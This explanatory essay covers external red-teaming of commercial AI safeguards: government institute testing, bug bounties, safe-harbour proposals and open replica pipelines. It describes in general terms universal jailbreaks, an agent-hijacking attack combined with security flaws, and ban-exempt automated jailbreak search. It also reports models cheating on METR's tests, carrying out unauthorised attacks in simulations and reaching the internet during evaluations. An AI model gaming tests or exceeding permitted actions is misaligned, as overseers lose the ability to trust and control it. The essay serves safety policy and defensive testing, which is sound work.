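Government testers have sometimes had more access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests of its biological safeguards that began in May 2025. UK AISI received unreleased prototypes and models with some guardrails removed, and OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so the testers could examine one part at a time.

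The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults were in product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation, so a test of the classifiers alone would have missed them. According to OpenAI, towards the end the institute needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and it set off many flags while developing them. In normal use, those flags would probably have led to a ban.

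CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first it thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI might easily have dismissed both flaws if it had assessed each one separately, which is another reason to test layered defences as a whole.

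Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave both institutes its classifiers' scores and architecture details, along with a list of known vulnerabilities. It also gave them models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defences. One universal jailbreak exposed such a basic weakness that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. The company says the extra information let testers concentrate on promising areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses".

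These arrangements provide much of the adaptive testing that *Position* says secrecy prevents. They do less to make results reproducible, because another laboratory can't repeat a test without similar access.

### What the public learns

Even the original testers can't always confirm that a fix worked. The Decoder reports that the UK institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the system it received.

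Even when a company fixes every vulnerability its testers report, readers don't know how many remain. In *ChatGPT Agent*, AI Lab Watch objected that although OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities outside teams found in its 2025 tests, nobody had shown how hard it would be to find more.

A method biologists use to count animals could help estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 12 jailbreaks, another finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's jailbreaks. If it has also found a third of all the others, its 10 jailbreaks are a third of the total, so there are about 30. The teams know of 18, which leaves 12 undiscovered. If the lists had 8 jailbreaks in common, the estimate would be 15 in total, with one undiscovered.

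The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the easy jailbreaks. The teams also have to agree on when two jailbreaks count as the same, and they have to test the same unchanged version, because a jailbreak the company has already fixed can't appear on the second list. OpenAI had five outside teams working on GPT-5.6, including the UK institute, so it could have arranged such a comparison and published the overlap without revealing any attack.

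Much of the public information about government testing currently comes from the companies. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, referred readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's posts for the improvements that resulted from its work. The UK AI Security Institute publishes more of its own research, some of it unwelcome to developers. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. On 23 November, it published a case study of how one component of an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitoring system is reliable.

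A government body that tests several companies' models can also make comparisons that outsiders can't. Davies, of the UK institute, says that system cards, academic papers and social media posts often conflict. But government institutes don't all use the same methods. According to Raconteur, a business magazine, both OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of common standards between the British and American institutes, and some critics say that such tests can't establish whether a model is safe.

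### Paying for jailbreaks

A bug bounty can admit many more people than a government agreement. Anthropic says that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks that require detailed technical knowledge. A company can therefore benefit from both.

Bounties described as public may still restrict who can take part. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's announcement of a public programme that let researchers chosen "via invitation and application" submit universal jailbreaks. OpenAI lists it in the GPT-5.5 system card as a biology bounty. Anthropic also chose the participants in its first classifier bounty from among applicants.

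The scope of a bounty affects what people look for. If a company pays only for universal jailbreaks in biology, a researcher has little financial reason to report a narrower attack, a weakness in cybersecurity filters or a flaw in how the company bans accounts. This may be a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but a lack of successful claims is not evidence of security in the areas the bounty excludes.

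Bounties also raise the question of when a researcher may publish. Hall and colleagues describe a widely held view among security specialists that researchers should disclose a flaw in stages, usually starting with a private report to the owner, and that the public should eventually find out. If a bounty's terms let the company postpone publication indefinitely, the company is paying researchers to keep quiet about flaws as well as to report them.

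Hall and colleagues warn against simply copying computer security procedures, because more parties may have a stake in an AI flaw and it can be unclear who they are. For example, if the same jailbreak works on three companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one company under a confidentiality agreement may be unable to warn the other two.

### Protection for uninvited researchers

Researchers outside these programmes often need permission to do their work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that leading companies' terms of service prohibit many of the methods researchers use to find flaws. Researchers who break the terms can lose accounts they need for other work, and might be sued. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney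 repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing pictures.

Longpre and colleagues say that this makes some researchers choose safer subjects, delay publication or share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and with other colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out people who were put off such research entirely. The evidence therefore doesn't show how common the problem is.

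"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises to outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed published rules. The rules would require researchers to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, stay within the permitted systems and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake.

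If the company disputed a researcher's good faith, a court would decide, and the researcher would have to justify their conduct there. But a company can waive only its own claims, so researchers could still face criminal prosecution. Longpre and colleagues want governments to give separate guidance on research that involves illegal material.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" compared companies' policies in March 2024 and found that existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI had extended its protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the paper still found the scope unclear. Companies can rewrite these policies at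 any time, so a researcher needs to check the current terms before starting.

Hall and colleagues compare the situation to the early years of computer security, when companies often responded to reports of flaws with legal threats. They note that developers have told some AI researchers to remove parts of their findings. Their study of anonymised data gives an example of what outsiders can contribute. Companies such as AOL and Netflix published records they believed nobody could trace to individuals. Outsiders then identified people in the data, and organisations became more cautious about publishing such records.

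### Could an attacker pose as a researcher?

A legal safe harbour gives attackers no new information about a classifier. It also gives them little legal cover, because anyone who uses a jailbreak to cause harm breaks its rules and loses the protection.

The technical safe harbour is riskier. Account bans are part of the layered defence, and the automated search in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* used accounts that were exempt from them. An attacker who obtained a similar exemption would have much more time to search for a jailbreak. Concluding afterwards that the attacker was not a genuine researcher would do little to reduce the harm if they had already extracted instructions for a weapon.

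Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers who study data from Meta's social media services. For companies unwilling to share control, the paper proposes an open appeals process for suspended accounts, ideally with independent reviewers.

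Approval in advance seems better suited to biological and cyber risks. The classifiers could stay on for researchers who are exempt from bans, and the tests could use harmless questions that the classifiers had been trained to block. Researchers could then measure how hard the classifiers are to defeat without obtaining anything dangerous. But if the company chooses only a few partner organisations, or excludes its critics, the scheme will have the same problem as existing access programmes. Longpre and colleagues recommend that a national research body help choose the partners.

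### How independent are chosen testers?

The critics mainly object that a company can influence its testers by choosing whom to invite. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees makes it easier to get into the company's programmes. They also quote a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other civil society groups that companies "cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework".

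Some chosen testers have nevertheless criticised the companies that admitted them. FAR.AI found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours of work on ChatGPT Agent but openly criticised OpenAI's approach, according to VentureBeat. FAR.AI warned that the safeguards depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its own report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected so much cheating on its tests that it didn't consider its main result a robust measurement. OpenAI's summary in the system card suggests that the behaviour may reflect better instruction-following and greater persistence. Because METR published separately, readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's interpretation.

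These examples show that a company's testers can speak freely, though a tester who expects to need access again still has a reason to be tactful. OpenAI says its long relationships with private red-teaming firms help them learn how its safeguards work, so they don't start from scratch with each model. That is an advantage, but the long relationships also give those firms more to lose if OpenAI stops inviting them. Although the UK institute doesn't depend on developers for income, it needs them to provide the inside view that made its tests so effective.

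A law can give testers access that a company isn't free to withdraw. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a provider that refuses.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they can see | What reaches the public | Who can end it |
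|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing | Institutes that have an agreement with the company | Often internal policies, prototypes and classifier results | The company's account and anything the institute publishes | Either side |
| Testing under contract | Firms the company hires | Whatever the company provides | The company's account; some firms publish their own | Mainly the company |
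| Bug bounty | Usually applicants the company selects | The product, sometimes with a description of its design | Depends on the rules of the bounty | The company |
| Safe harbour, as Longpre and colleagues propose | Anyone who follows the rules | The ordinary product | The findings, after a delay | The company, for future research |
| Evaluation under the EU's AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | The model, possibly including source code | Depends on what the Commission releases | The Commission |

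### Does full disclosure arm attackers?

Companies reply that they can't give everyone the information they give selected testers, because attackers would use it too. The UK institute's results on GPT-5.6 make this concern credible, since its testers often needed only hours when they could see the policies and the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI's card doesn't report how long the same people would have needed without that information, so it is impossible to tell how much the information helped.

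Hall and colleagues, who generally favour transparency, identify a problem that has no good equivalent in computer security. Developers often train and adjust AI systems to score well on some measure, and publishing the measure can make it easier to game. But people who don't know the measure may seriously misunderstand the system when they analyse it. This is a reason to show such measures to some testers without publishing them.

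Giving outside testers deep access also carries risks. OpenAI disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations run with weaker safeguards than customers get. In the UK institute's case, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the cyber classifiers to measure what the model could do. The GPT-5.6 card also describes a test in which the model ran code on an external service and set off a security alert at the institute. A company can reasonably require testers to have secure facilities before giving them a powerful model without its usual filters.

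None of this justifies keeping the results secret. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones in a deliberately difficult test set. An attacker learns from this that about a fifth of the cybersecurity examples got through, but not which ones. Companies could likewise publish how long outside testers needed, what the testers could see and which version they tested. Companies could also promise in advance to let testers publish their conclusions, even if some technical details had to stay confidential.

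### Testing an open copy

Researchers can avoid part of this dilemma by building a public system with the same structure as a commercial one. Anyone can attack it, read its code and publish the results, and no company can suspend their accounts. McKenzie and colleagues did this with the STACK pipeline.

An open copy of the pipeline can also meet several practical needs that Longpre and colleagues describe. Researchers often need a version that doesn't change, access to the model's internal calculations, and a way to tell whether the model, a filter or the user interface stopped an answer. According to the paper, researchers already do much of their work on Meta's downloadable Llama models, partly because they can run them without risking an account.

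OpenAI has described its safeguards in enough detail for outsiders to build a rough copy. The company says the second stage of its monitoring system resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it has released for others to run. A laboratory could combine this model with an open language model and a fast classifier that recognises dangerous subjects. It could also train a classifier on the open language model's internal activity, as OpenAI does with its own models.

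The copy would still differ from the commercial system in its training data, thresholds and account monitoring, so a 20% attack success rate on one would not imply a 20% rate on the other. The copy would be most useful for comparing designs, for example by testing whether adding a second filter gives more protection than improving the first.

A developer or government institute could check how far results from a copy apply to the commercial system. It could run the same 50 attacks on both, rank them by success on each, and publish how closely the two rankings agreed, without naming the attacks that worked on the commercial system. Close agreement would give outsiders more reason to trust conclusions drawn from the copy. The developer or institute would need to repeat the test after major changes to either system.

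A public test system that very closely copies the commercial product would also help attackers, who could practise on it unnoticed. To limit this risk, the test system can arrange its layers in the same way but use filters built from a different model and trained on different data.
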